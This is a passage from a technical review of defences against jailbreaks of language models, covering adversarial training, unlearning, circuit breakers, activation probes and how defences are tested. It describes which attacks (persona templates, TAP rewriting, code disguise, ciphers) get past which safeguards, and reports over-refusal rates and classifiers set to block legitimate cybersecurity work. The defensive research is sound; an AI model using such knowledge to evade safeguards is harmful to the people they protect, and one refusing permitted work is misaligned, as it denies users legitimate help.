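|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 30.5 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Targeted LAT | 8.6 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| ReFAT | 7.2 | 18.9 | 16.7% |
| Target-free | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 14.6 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| ReFAT | 5.2 | 18.7 | 29.9% |
| Target-free | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 55.0 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
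| Targeted LAT | 11.1 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 10.4 | 22.3 | 3.6% |
| Target-free | 4.7 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

The older methods still worked well against the six attacks but did little against the code disguise. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of behaviour in those methods' training. Targeted LAT repeatedly pushes the model towards fixed harmful answers, and removing the refusal direction tends to produce plain compliance. By contrast, some of the 64 vectors made the model answer in code, play a role or switch languages, although the training data contained no jailbreaks that had these effects.

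On Llama, the older methods also increased over-refusal more here than in their original tests, which had found almost no increase. Targeted LAT nearly quadrupled it and ReFAT tripled it. The figures for the target-free method may somewhat understate its over-refusal, because Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 borderline prompts from the benchmark they used to measure it. Results for the same method also vary between studies. Chen and colleagues found LAT made Mistral refuse 4.7% of borderline prompts, far below the range Papernotes gives for LAT and circuit breakers. Differences in the harmless training data could account for much of this gap.

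An experiment on Qwen tested whether the variety of disturbances matters. Refusal training without disturbances left the model most vulnerable, and training with a single targeted vector helped somewhat. Using 512 vectors helped much more, but the 64 most dissimilar ones worked just as well. Since the other settings stayed the same, this is good evidence that the variety of the vectors matters more than their number.

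### Attacks outside the trained range

None of these methods requires the developer to have seen a jailbreak prompt, but each relies on an assumption about what jailbreaks do.

| Method | What the developer supplies | Assumption about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted LAT | Harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer; ordinary conversations | They have effects like those of a small disturbance that leads to such an answer |
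| ReFAT | Harmful requests with refusals; harmless requests with answers | They weaken the refusal direction |
| *Steering Beyond the Support* | Plain harmful requests; harmless and borderline prompts | They have effects like those of adding one of the learned vectors |

The training does not guarantee protection against attacks that change the activations in other ways. A model trained with LAT may comply if an attack disturbs its activations by more than the limit $\epsilon$, or leads to a kind of answer missing from the training data. ReFAT offers no direct protection against an attack that leaves the refusal direction alone and works through a different signal. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, an unfamiliar attack could produce an activation in a region where the additional network has learned no useful slope, so the defence might barely move the activation or move it the wrong way.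 Papernotes lists ciphers and base64 as likely examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, since adding vectors explores only straight lines around the model's usual activations, while real jailbreaks probably change them in more complicated ways.

Rewritten requests are a more ordinary problem. Among the six attacks in the table from Chen and colleagues, TAP, which uses another language model to revise a request repeatedly, remained the most harmful against both LAT and ReFAT on all three models. On Mistral, its ratings were 19.3 against LAT and 17.6 against ReFAT. One likely reason is that LAT and ReFAT start from a plain request that the model recognises as harmful, then disturb the activations, whereas a rewritten request may never produce a clear signal of harm. Dabas and colleagues' training on combinations of jailbreak skills avoids this gap because it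 uses reworded prompts, but it depends on a collection of known tactics.

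## Unlearning the harmful content instead

Jailbreak prompts can take very different forms, such as a character template, a string of nonsense tokens or a request disguised as code, but an attacker who uses them to ask how to make a bomb wants the same answer each time. Some researchers therefore argue that a defender should make the model forget that answer instead of targeting the wording of the prompts. This approach requires no examples of jailbreaks.

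Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Unlearning*, made the fullest case for unlearning harmful content. They plotted activations from Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. Plain harmful questions formed one cluster, but the same questions inside jailbreak prompts formed new ones. This may be why a model trained to refuse plain questions fails to recognise them in jailbreak prompts. Harmful answers, given to the model without any question, clustered together, apart from harmless answers. But the harmless answers were also about harmless subjects, so the two groups may have separated by topic. Comparing instructions for committing fraud with instructions for detecting it would be a fairer test.

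### Eraser

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, built an early defence on this argument. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with the loss

$$L = \max(0,\, \gamma + L_f) + L_h + L_r.$$

$L_f$ is the log-probability of harmful answers to 520 requests, so lowering it makes those answers less likely. $L_h$ keeps the model's knowledge of what the answers mention close to the original model's, and $L_r$ does the same for its refusals. The harmful answers came from an uncensored public model, because Lu and colleagues expected different answers to the same question to be similar. They put random text before and after each request to imitate a jailbreak.

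The forgetting term switches off once $L_f$ falls below $-\gamma$. Lu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2. If $L_f$ is averaged over tokens, forgetting stops when the answer's tokens have a typical probability of about 14%.

Eraser cut the success rate of the AIM persona template from 19.61% to 0.57% without lowering the average score on seven general tests. Its training term for retaining knowledge matters because forgetting can spread to harmless information. The original model listed nine specific uses for potassium nitrate, which also serves as a fertiliser and food preservative, but a model trained only to forget bomb-making gave none.

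Lu and colleagues then replaced the harmful answers with random tokens. Training the model to forget these tokens, without the two protective terms, lowered AIM's success rate to 5.38% and the model's scores on the general tests by about two points, so damaging a model is enough to stop many jailbreaks. Adding the protective terms back raised the success rate to 19.03%. Lu and colleagues conclude that forgetting harmful text contributes to Eraser's defence.

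This control may have tested very little, though, because random tokens already have a typical probability far below 14%. With the same threshold, the forgetting term would have been zero from the start. A threshold suited to random text would make the comparison fair.

### Safe Unlearning

Safe Unlearning also has three terms:

$$L = L_g + a\,L_r + b\,L_h, \qquad L_h = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{P(r \mid q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r \mid q)}\right)\right]$$

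$L_g$ rewards helpful answers to ordinary requests, and $L_r$ rewards refusals of harmful ones. $L_h$ makes the model forget harmful answers. It compares the model's probability of giving a harmful answer $r$ to question $q$ with that of a fixed reference model. $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the terms, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the forgetting slows down.

The usual method, gradient ascent, keeps pushing the harmful answer's probability down however low it already is, and it does not specify what the model should write instead. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it often produced repetitive nonsense in response to jailbreaks. With $L_h$, the strength of the push is

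$$w = \frac{\beta\, P^{\beta}}{P^{\beta} + P_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the two probabilities are equal at the start, $w$ is initially 0.5. Once the harmful answer is 100 times less likely, $w$ is about 0.01, or 2% of its initial value, so the other two terms dominate the training.

The training set contained 100 harmful questions and no jailbreak prompts. Each question came with one refusal and five harmful answers, which the researchers chose from 20 samples to be as different as possible. They added 500 ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities. For the test, they put 100 questions from another collection into 20 jailbreak prompts. The table gives percentages, with over-refusal on XSTest in the last column. "Refusal training" means the same method without $L_h$.

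| Model and training | Jailbreak success | Questions with any unsafe answer | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, original | 82.6 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| Refusal training | 68.6 | 100.0 | 30.0 |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.4 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 79.8 | 100.0 | 3.6 |
| Refusal training | 38.5 | 100.0 | 26.4 |
| Safe Unlearning | 6.9 | 70.0 | 19.6 |

Refusal training alone left most jailbreaks working on Vicuna, so the forgetting term matters. Unlearning with only 20 training questions cut its jailbreak success rate from 82.6% to 7.7%. By comparison, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose developers used about 100,000 safety examples, answered 21.9% of the same prompts even with an added safety instruction.

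The results are worse in the middle column, where a question counts as a failure if the plain version or any of its 20 jailbreak versions got an unsafe answer. This is close to Proud and Fram's demand that no wording should work. By that measure, Vicuna still failed on 45% of the questions and Mistral on 70%. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of these answers only agree to help and describe no harmful action, so the true figures may be much lower.

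Over-refusal tripled on Vicuna and rose more than fivefold on Mistral. Refusal training without the forgetting term raised it even more, so forgetting is probably not the main cause.

### The ripple effect

Surprisingly, unlearning with 20 questions could protect a model on subjects those questions never mention. The revised paper, *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, calls this the ripple effect. A model that unlearns the steps for theft may also unlearn the steps for making a bomb. The effect appeared in more than 100 runs across several models, attacks and defences. With 100 training examples, unlearning reduced attack success on unseen questions from more than 70% to less than 10%.

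The effect also appeared in larger models. One attack writes the start of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Zhang and colleagues found that this attack succeeded 90% of the time on Qwen2.5-32B, 91% after refusal training and 0% after Safe Unlearning. The model's MMLU score did not change.

The proposed explanation for the ripple effect is that harmful answers are similar to each other. Answers about different crimes share steps, such as using a fake ID, and stock phrases, such as "Here are a few methods", and they have similar activations. In one example, a user asks how to throw a friend's phone in a river and blame someone else. Unlearning cut the probability of "Here" at the start of a sentence offering methods from 0.42 to about one in 100 billion. In an answer about unusual Christmas traditions, the probability of the same word fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. The model had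 therefore unlearned the phrase only in answers to harmful requests.

This explanation somewhat undermines the original argument. Unlearning how to steal cannot remove much knowledge of explosives, so if the model also stops explaining how to build bombs, it has probably lost something other than the facts. A likely candidate is its tendency to comply with harmful requests. JPU and Layer-AdvPatcher target something close to this tendency.

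Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, provide independent evidence for this reading. They looked for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary instructions, and set those weights to zero. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. The weights they identified from malware requests also affected hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

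The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, and training on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues conclude that pruning disrupts the model's ability to produce harmful answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. When they tried to remove factual knowledge with the same method, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities.

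The researchers studied pruning, not Safe Unlearning, so the two effects may have different causes. In their tests, harmful answers depended on a separable set of weights mainly in models with safety training. A Mistral-7B chat model without such training showed no separation once they disabled refusal. Yet Safe Unlearning worked on a Mistral-7B chat model. Part of its success there may come from the refusal term, which gives the model an alternative to the harmful answer.

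### Where the ripple stops

Zhang and colleagues expect open-ended requests to be harder to unlearn. Answers about building a bomb list similar materials and steps, but persuasive articles for the same false historical claim can use entirely different arguments, so forgetting one article does little to prevent another. The fake charity appeal is also open-ended. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to treat knowledge whose harm depends on context, such as facts about nitroglycerin, which is both an explosive and a heart medicine.

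Other tests of content unlearning have been less favourable. *Exclusive Unlearning* compared methods on four small models while specialising them in medicine. Gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples reduced the success rate of plain harmful questions to zero, but 20 unfamiliar jailbreak prompts still worked 21% to 42% of the time. Unlike Safe Unlearning, this version had no refusal term, which may explain part of the difference.

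With an adapted version of Eraser, jailbreaks succeeded less than 1% of the time on one Llama model but 40% to 45% of the time on OLMo-2-7B, compared with 27% to 29% on OLMo-2-7B before any training. Medical training alone had almost the same effect on OLMo-2-7B, so Eraser did not make the model more vulnerable, but it hardly helped. These failures fit the finding by Wang and colleagues that jailbreaks that still work after unlearning bypass the parameters it changed.

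### Protecting useful neurons

Constrained knowledge unlearning (CKU) tries to limit the damage that forgetting does to a model's other abilities. In *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) first score each parameter in the model's MLP layers by how much it contributes to answering ordinary instructions. They call these parameters neurons and score them with SNIP, which Wang and colleagues also used. CKU then freezes the top-scoring 80% and updates the rest by gradient ascent on harmful answers. JPU, by contrast, uses importance scores to choose which parameters to change.

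On Llama-2-7B-Chat, CKU reduced AutoDAN's success rate on new requests from 27.10% to 12.71%. The average score on five general tests barely changed, from 57.54% to 57.51%. CKU was much less effective against the decoding attack that Wang and colleagues also used on JPU. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the attack still succeeded 71% of the time, down from 92%. Li and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so some of the answers counted in the 71% may be useless to an attacker.

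The choice of neurons made only a small difference. When Li and colleagues selected neurons at random, GCG succeeded 2.16% of the time instead of 1.20%, and the average test score was 0.4 points lower. The limit on how much of the model can change may matter more than which parts CKU protects.

### Tracing a harmful word to a layer

SafeLLM looks for the place where the model produces harmful content. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, treat each MLP as a memory, as *EVA* does. Its output is a sum,

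$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a stored vector and $m_i$ measures how strongly the input activates it. SafeLLM first has the model answer a prompt, then rates the answer using an outside classifier and the model's own judgement. If the rating is too high, SafeLLM estimates how much each stored vector promotes each word of the answer by comparing $m_i v_i$ with the vector for that word. Suppose $m_i$ is 2, $v_i$ is $(1, 0.5)$ and the word's vector is $(3, 2)$. The contribution is $2 \times (1 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 2) = 8$.

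After choosing the word with the highest score, SafeLLM switches off the MLP in one layer at a time to see where this lowers the word's probability most. It then calculates a change $\Delta$ to that layer's output weights:

$$\min_\Delta \lVert \Delta K_s - E \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Delta K_c \rVert \le \epsilon\, \lVert K_c \rVert$$

$K_s$ contains the activation patterns that lead to the harmful word, and $E$ is the change needed in what they retrieve. $K_c$ contains patterns from harmless text. The constraint limits how much the edit can change the layer's output for those patterns.

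On Vicuna-7B, SafeLLM reduced jailbreak success on StrongREJECT, a public set of questions, from 79.7% to 6.2%, compared with 6.5% for CKU, 6.9% for Safe Unlearning and 8.7% for Eraser. On Llama 2, Safe Unlearning did slightly better than SafeLLM. Safe Unlearning trains the whole model without locating anything, so these results give little reason to think that tracing harmful words improves the defence. Boglioni and colleagues also found that unlearning can suppress information without changing the weights that store it.

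Li and colleagues describe SafeLLM's forgetting as irreversible because the model still resisted the same categories of jailbreak when they retested it. That test does not show whether retraining could bring the harmful answers back.

### Redirecting the harmful answer

Circuit breakers act while the model is writing a harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original model's. Their main method, representation rerouting, uses the loss

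$$L = c_s\,\mathbb{E}_{D_s}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(h, h'))\big] + c_r\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\lVert h - h' \rVert_2\big].$$

$D_s$ contains harmful text, and $D_r$, the retain set, contains harmless text. $h$ is the original model's activation, and $h'$ is the activation of the model being trained. The left-hand term, which does the rerouting, pushes the cosine similarity between $h$ and $h'$ on harmful text down to zero. For example, if $h$ is $(3, 4)$, the similarity is zero when $h'$ is $(4, -3)$, because the two vectors are at right angles. The right-hand term keeps activations on harmless text close to the original. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting term and ends with equal weight on both.

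A well-trained chat model rarely writes harmful answers, so Zou and colleagues included harmful answers without the requests that would normally lead to them. This activates the representations they wanted to redirect and avoids triggering a refusal. For Llama 3, they also put refusals in the retain set to preserve the model's existing safeguards.

Circuit breakers reduced the average success rate of plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B, while scores on general tests fell by less than 1%. One attack, which manipulated the refusal direction inside the model, succeeded 91.2% of the time on the original Llama and 8.7% of the time with circuit breakers. The protection therefore does not depend mainly on the refusal signal, which many jailbreaks weaken.

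Circuit breakers disrupt a model's use of harmful knowledge rather than deleting it, and the model often produces gibberish as a result. Zhang and colleagues found that models with circuit breakers gave nonsensical answers to jailbreaks more often than models with Safe Unlearning, which usually refused. Neither response helps an attacker, but a user whose harmless request sets off the circuit breaker gets no explanation.

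Zou and colleagues also left the model unchanged and used a probe to monitor its activations on every token of the answer. If the probe flagged a token, the software replaced the answer with a refusal. Across plain requests and four attacks, the better probe reduced the average success rate on Mistral to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for rerouting. On Llama, the figures were 6.8% and 3.1%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from checking the answer instead of the prompt, which a defender can do without making the model forget anything. But these attackers did not try to fool the probe, so it may work less well in practice.

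### Which target to choose

Making a model forget harmful answers can protect it against new wordings, but the defender has to cover every harmful subject. Forgetting jailbreak features could protect the model on every subject at once, though this requires examples of attacks and depends on new attacks using the same features. A list of subjects is probably easier to maintain than a list of attacks, because attackers can invent new wordings faster than new kinds of harm.

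The ripple effect shortens the list of subjects, though it is unclear by how much. Orgad and colleagues saw strong transfer between almost all pairs of harm categories. Zou and colleagues, who trained circuit breakers on one category at a time, found that protection against other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the trained one. Training on a broad category of harmful and illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime. A defender should therefore include some examples from every subject that matters.

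*Exclusive Unlearning* avoids this problem by listing only what the model should keep. It samples text from the model and trains the model to make near-random predictions on it, while ordinary training preserves a chosen field. When the field was medicine, the 20 jailbreak prompts succeeded at most 0.3% of the time on all four models. But the model loses most of its general-purpose abilities, so the method could suit a hospital chatbot, but not a product that people also use for programming or writing letters.

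Legitimate uses are a more difficult problem for content unlearning, because the same fact can be used for harmful and legitimate purposes. After SafeLLM suppressed an answer about poisoning a dog with a muscle relaxant, the model could still explain what the drug does in surgery. A doctor would want that explanation, but it leaves much of the dangerous knowledge available to anyone who words the question harmlessly. Removing the fact would cause the kind of loss that Lu and colleagues saw with potassium nitrate. Better localisation cannot solve this, because the defender has to decide whether anyone should get the information at all.

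Forgetting jailbreak features does similar damage, but to abilities such as playing a character, which are useful to far more people than detailed knowledge of toxins.

In practice, the two approaches are more similar than their names suggest. The most successful content methods seem to change how a model uses harmful knowledge more than whether it has that knowledge. JPU, which starts from jailbreaks, also ends up training the model to refuse. The main difference is that the defender has to supply attack prompts for JPU and harmful answers for Safe Unlearning and circuit breakers.

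JPU outperformed the content methods in tests by Wang and colleagues, but only JPU had been trained on attack prompts, so the results do not establish which approach is better. A fairer comparison would use attack methods and harmful subjects that none of the methods had been trained on.

Until someone runs that comparison, the better target depends on the harm. Unlearning the content is reasonable for instructions on producing a toxin, because different answers share many steps. To prevent the model from writing a fake charity appeal, the defender has to target the jailbreak template or the model's decision to comply.

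## Testing whether the defence holds and what it costs

Two jailbreak defences with the same attack success rate may offer very different protection, because researchers test them in different ways. For example, JPU's main test reused the 50 requests from its training, whereas Saiyed and colleagues let attackers search for weaknesses in the defended model itself. The defences' side effects are also hard to compare, because a test of general knowledge can miss damage that users would notice at once.

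### From familiar prompts to retraining

Suppose a developer builds a defence from ten jailbreak templates and 50 harmful requests. The table lists the possible tests in order of strictness.

| Test | What differs from training | What passing it shows |
|---|---|---|
| New requests in known wrappers | The request | The defence has not just memorised its 50 requests |
| New wordings of known attacks | The request and the template's text | The defence does not depend on exact phrases |
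| Held-out attack families | The whole method of attack | The protection extends beyond the methods used to build it |
| Adaptive attacks | The attacker adjusts to the defended model | Weaknesses are hard to find with a stated amount of effort |
| Further fine-tuning | The model's weights | A stated amount of retraining does not undo the defence |

A model could pass either of the first two tests by learning to recognise the style of its training templates. Success on held-out attack families is better evidence that attacks share features, but a model that had become more cautious about everything would also succeed, so testers need to include harmless prompts. They also need more than one held-out family. JPU's protection, for example, carried over to one unfamiliar method far better than to another.

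Adaptive tests have no natural end, because an attacker can always keep trying. The result depends on how many attempts the attacker makes, what they can see and how skilled they are. Derya and Sunar, for example, broke JBShield more often than its developers had. Developers can also test with both old and new attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then searching for new ones with automated attackers. The reruns show whether an old weakness has returned but can't find new ones.

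Testing whether the defence survives fine-tuning matters if attackers can download the weights or retrain the model through the developer's service. The test is less important for jailbreak features than for content unlearning, which is supposed to remove the knowledge an attacker wants. Someone who can retrain a model can train away its refusals and then ask for harmful content directly, without a jailbreak. The test is also useful for checking accidental damage, since a business that fine-tunes a model for customer service might weaken the defence.

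### An attacker that learns

Many adaptive tests use a fixed search procedure, but in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) train the attacker as well as the defender. Their attacker is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that starts with ideas from ten papers on jailbreaks. It writes prompts, revises the ones that fail, and trains on the ones that work. The researchers then train the defender to refuse the successful prompts, and the cycle repeats.

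The first defender was a model with circuit breakers. The researchers gave the attacker eight tries at each of 100 harmful requests not used in training, and counted a request as broken if any try worked. The attacker broke 55% of the requests before its training and 73% afterwards. It also broke 57% on a model with latent adversarial training (LAT), although it had never trained against that model.

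These rates are far higher than those in the original tests of the two defences. Part of the difference comes from counting eight tries as one. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With eight tries, a rate of 73% corresponds to a $p$ of only about 15%.

Training the defender on the successful prompts cut the attacker's success rate from 73% to 4%. The attacker then trained against this stronger defender and reached 9%. A second round of defence lowered the rate to 7%, a difference of two requests out of 100. The experiment ended before any attacker trained against the final defender. The twice-trained attacker reached 60% against the LAT model, which stayed the same throughout.

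The remaining 7% applies only to an attacker who stops after eight tries. It corresponds to about 0.9% per try, so by the same formula an attacker with 100 tries would break about 60% of the requests. The true figure is probably lower, because some requests are much harder to break than others and the formula assumes they are all equally hard.

The defender in this experiment learns through ordinary refusal training on constantly renewed attacks, with no search for jailbreak features. Researchers who propose forgetting such features should therefore compare their results with this simpler method on the same attacks.

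### How an average hides a working attack

Wang and colleagues also tested their final defender on five attacks that the attacker's ten source papers did not cover. Three never worked, one worked 1.25% of the time and one worked 38% of the time. The average is

$$\frac{0 + 0 + 0 + 1.25 + 38}{5} = 7.85\%.$$

An attacker who knows which of the five attacks works will use it rather than pick one at random, and will succeed 38% of the time. The average also depends on how many weak attacks the tester includes. Adding 15 attacks that never work would lower it to about 2% without making the model any safer.

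The 38% comes from a rule-based check. By that check, the attack always worked on the original circuit-breaker model, but a language model judged that the defence had mostly held against the same attack. Some of the remaining successes may therefore be useless to an attacker.

A tester can avoid the averaging problem by reporting the most successful attack, or by counting the requests for which at least one attack succeeded, as Zhang and colleagues did for Safe Unlearning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a worst-case figure for how often the model withstands attackers who adapt during a conversation. OpenAI ran this test without its other safeguards, so the figure reflects the model alone.

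### Removing information and hiding it

A defence that withstands every available prompt may still have left the unwanted information in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a precise definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Removal is complete if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the true answer been 1949. In symbols,

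$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ stands for the weights before unlearning, and $U$ is the unlearning method. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. At zero, the weights contain no trace of the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They took a model that had unlearned a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and checked whether it recovered the others. The facts were unrelated to one another, so the model could not have worked out the others from the retraining. For facts from the model's original training, accuracy on the others returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining, so the three unlearning methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

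Deeb and Roger got a different result for invented birthdays, which they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the methods, accuracy recovered to less than 35% of the comparison level. Unlearning may therefore look more thorough on planted information than on what a model learned naturally. This is a reason for caution about experiments like that of Boglioni and colleagues, who planted personal details in known weights.

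The test can show that a model still contains hidden facts, but passing it doesn't prove that the facts were removed, because each might be hidden separately. Tests of outputs provide even weaker evidence. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) argues that such tests cannot prove that data are gone from a trained network, and that any proof must rely on how the developer computed the new model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that models that had apparently forgotten their forget set still differed internally from models retrained without it.

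Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, distinguish three degrees of forgetting:

- Behavioural suppression means that the model no longer gives the answer to ordinary prompts.
- Representation-level attenuation means that the information has become weaker inside the model but may be partly recoverable.
- True forgetting means that the model is equivalent to one trained without the forget set.

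When the knowledge is hazardous, Shankar and colleagues consider anything less than true forgetting an inadequate defence. None of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, and researchers have recovered capabilities that models had apparently unlearned.

That standard doesn't fit jailbreak features well. A model learns to play characters from novels, scripts and conversations throughout its training data, so no particular set of documents teaches the ability. A model trained without any of them would be much less useful. A more sensible goal is for the feature to remain but stop affecting refusal, as happened with tense in ASGuard. By the survey's definitions, this would be suppression or attenuation, and it could be enough if no prompt can reverse it.

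Deeb and Roger accept that a model could in principle resist jailbreaks without losing any information. They still prefer removing information, because testers cannot try every jailbreak and tend to overestimate how well a model resists them.

### Whether more selective unlearning lasts longer

Unlearning may be easy to undo because current methods change the wrong part of the model's representations. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) examined the directions along which activations vary most on the forget set. Many of these directions represent common words and broad subjects, which harmless text also uses. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions accounted for 36% of the variation on the retain set. Standard unlearning methods concentrated their changes in these shared directions, which damaged ordinary abilities. Later retraining concentrated its changes in the same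 directions, so the unlearning was easy to undo.

RepSelect weakens these shared directions before each change to the weights:

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

Here $a$ is an activation that contributes to the weight change, $v_i$ is one of the $k$ most prominent directions, $\lambda_i$ measures how prominent that direction is, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of these values. If $\lambda_i$ is ten times as large as $\lambda_{\min}$, the formula keeps one-tenth of the activation's score along $v_i$. The weight change then mainly affects directions specific to the forget set.

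Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods on three models. To keep the comparison fair, they stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text differed from the original model's by a set amount. After retraining, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as the best alternative's. MMLU scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original. In their tests, knowing how RepSelect works did not help an attacker.

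The ratios are large partly because the limit on drift was so strict that some of the other methods hardly unlearned anything. RepSelect also held up much better for knowledge than for tendencies. On Llama, retraining raised the average probability per token from 0.017 to 0.033 for answers about hazardous biology, but from 0.128 to 0.178 for answers that encourage cruelty to animals, which left the latter only about 13% below its original value. Sondej and colleagues point out that small reductions multiply over a long answer, since $0.87^{50}$ is about 0.001. But this applies to one particular 50-token answer, and the model might give the same advice in other words. Shankar and colleagues describe this problem in another unlearning method, which shifted probability from the forgotten answer to paraphrases of it.

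Complying with a jailbreak is more like a tendency than a piece of knowledge, so the weaker result is more relevant, though Sondej and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) gives some support for selectivity using a method closer to the proposal, unlearning through SAE features. Targeting more selective features generally removed more of the intended information for the same loss of other information, although the selectivity score did not rank every feature correctly.

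### Measuring what the model loses

A model that refuses everything would pass every test of its resistance to jailbreaks. Researchers therefore also measure how much of its usefulness remains.

| Cost | Common measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that the model refuses, as in XSTest | Refusals of harmless prompts unlike those in the test |
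| Lost knowledge | Multiple-choice exam questions, as in MMLU | Whether the model can still write a usable answer |
| Lost fluency | Another model's rating of the text | Well-written answers that ignore the request |
| Weaker instruction following | Instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, as in IFEval | Loss of a particular ability, such as playing a character |

A single benchmark can be badly misleading about how useful a defended model is. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the LAT and circuit-breaker models scored similarly on MMLU (61.9% and 63.6%), but on IFEval, which tests instruction following, the LAT model scored 24.2% and the circuit-breaker model 60.1%. CC-Delta also harmed instruction following more than the other abilities tested.

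An average score can hide losses on individual tests, just as an average attack success rate can hide one attack that works. The final defender averaged 56.3% over 11 tests, almost the same as the 56.2% of the circuit-breaker model it started from. But its score fell by 6 points on IFEval and by 7 on school mathematics. Gains on other tests, including 14 points on one programming test, offset these losses in the average.

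Over-refusal scores also depend on the training data. Wang and colleagues included XSTest in their defender's training to prevent over-refusal, so XSTest could no longer measure it independently. A fall in XSTest refusals, like the one JPU achieved, is better evidence of reduced over-refusal if the training set contained nothing similar to XSTest.

The standard tests don't measure the side effect that matters most for selective forgetting, the loss of harmless uses of whatever the jailbreak exploits. Barez and colleagues warn that some bypasses depend on necessary functions, so this loss is likely. Testers can measure it by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak wrappers, such as asking the rule-free character to write a bake-sale notice. JBShield's detector failed a test of this kind on two of the five models. If a defence blocks the charity appeal but allows the bake-sale notice,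 it has probably separated the harmful use from the harmless one.

### What developers use in 2026

Companies that run large chat models rely mainly on refusal training and on detecting harmful conversations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its current approach in January 2026. A probe on the model's activations screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier, which checks both the user's messages and the model's answers. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the previous version.

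The probe reads the kind of internal signal that a feature-based defence would change, but it leaves the model unchanged. Anthropic expects internal signals to be much harder to manipulate than the model's answers. However, Derya and Sunar often got past JBShield's detector, which also reads activations, so these signals can still be manipulated.

In a month of real use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The first version had refused an extra 0.38%. These rates are much lower than those on XSTest because very few ordinary queries sound dangerous.

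In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report paying people to attack the system. The attackers had to find one strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one such vulnerability and no strategy that worked on all eight questions.

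This is a demanding adaptive test, but one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is too few to rank the system against its predecessors. Attackers found five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier two-stage version without probes. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7, so finding only one could easily be luck. Experts outside the paid programme also broke the earlier version completely, with considerable effort and automated tools.

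The same trade-off between safety and over-refusal appears in newer systems. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block more borderline requests than before, accepting that this would also stop more legitimate work. It also uses access controls, safety training and after-the-fact monitoring. When a classifier flags a biology request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch.

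OpenAI uses similar layers. It added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that read the model's activations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusal training, classifiers and offline detection as the main protections against misuse for cyberattacks. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

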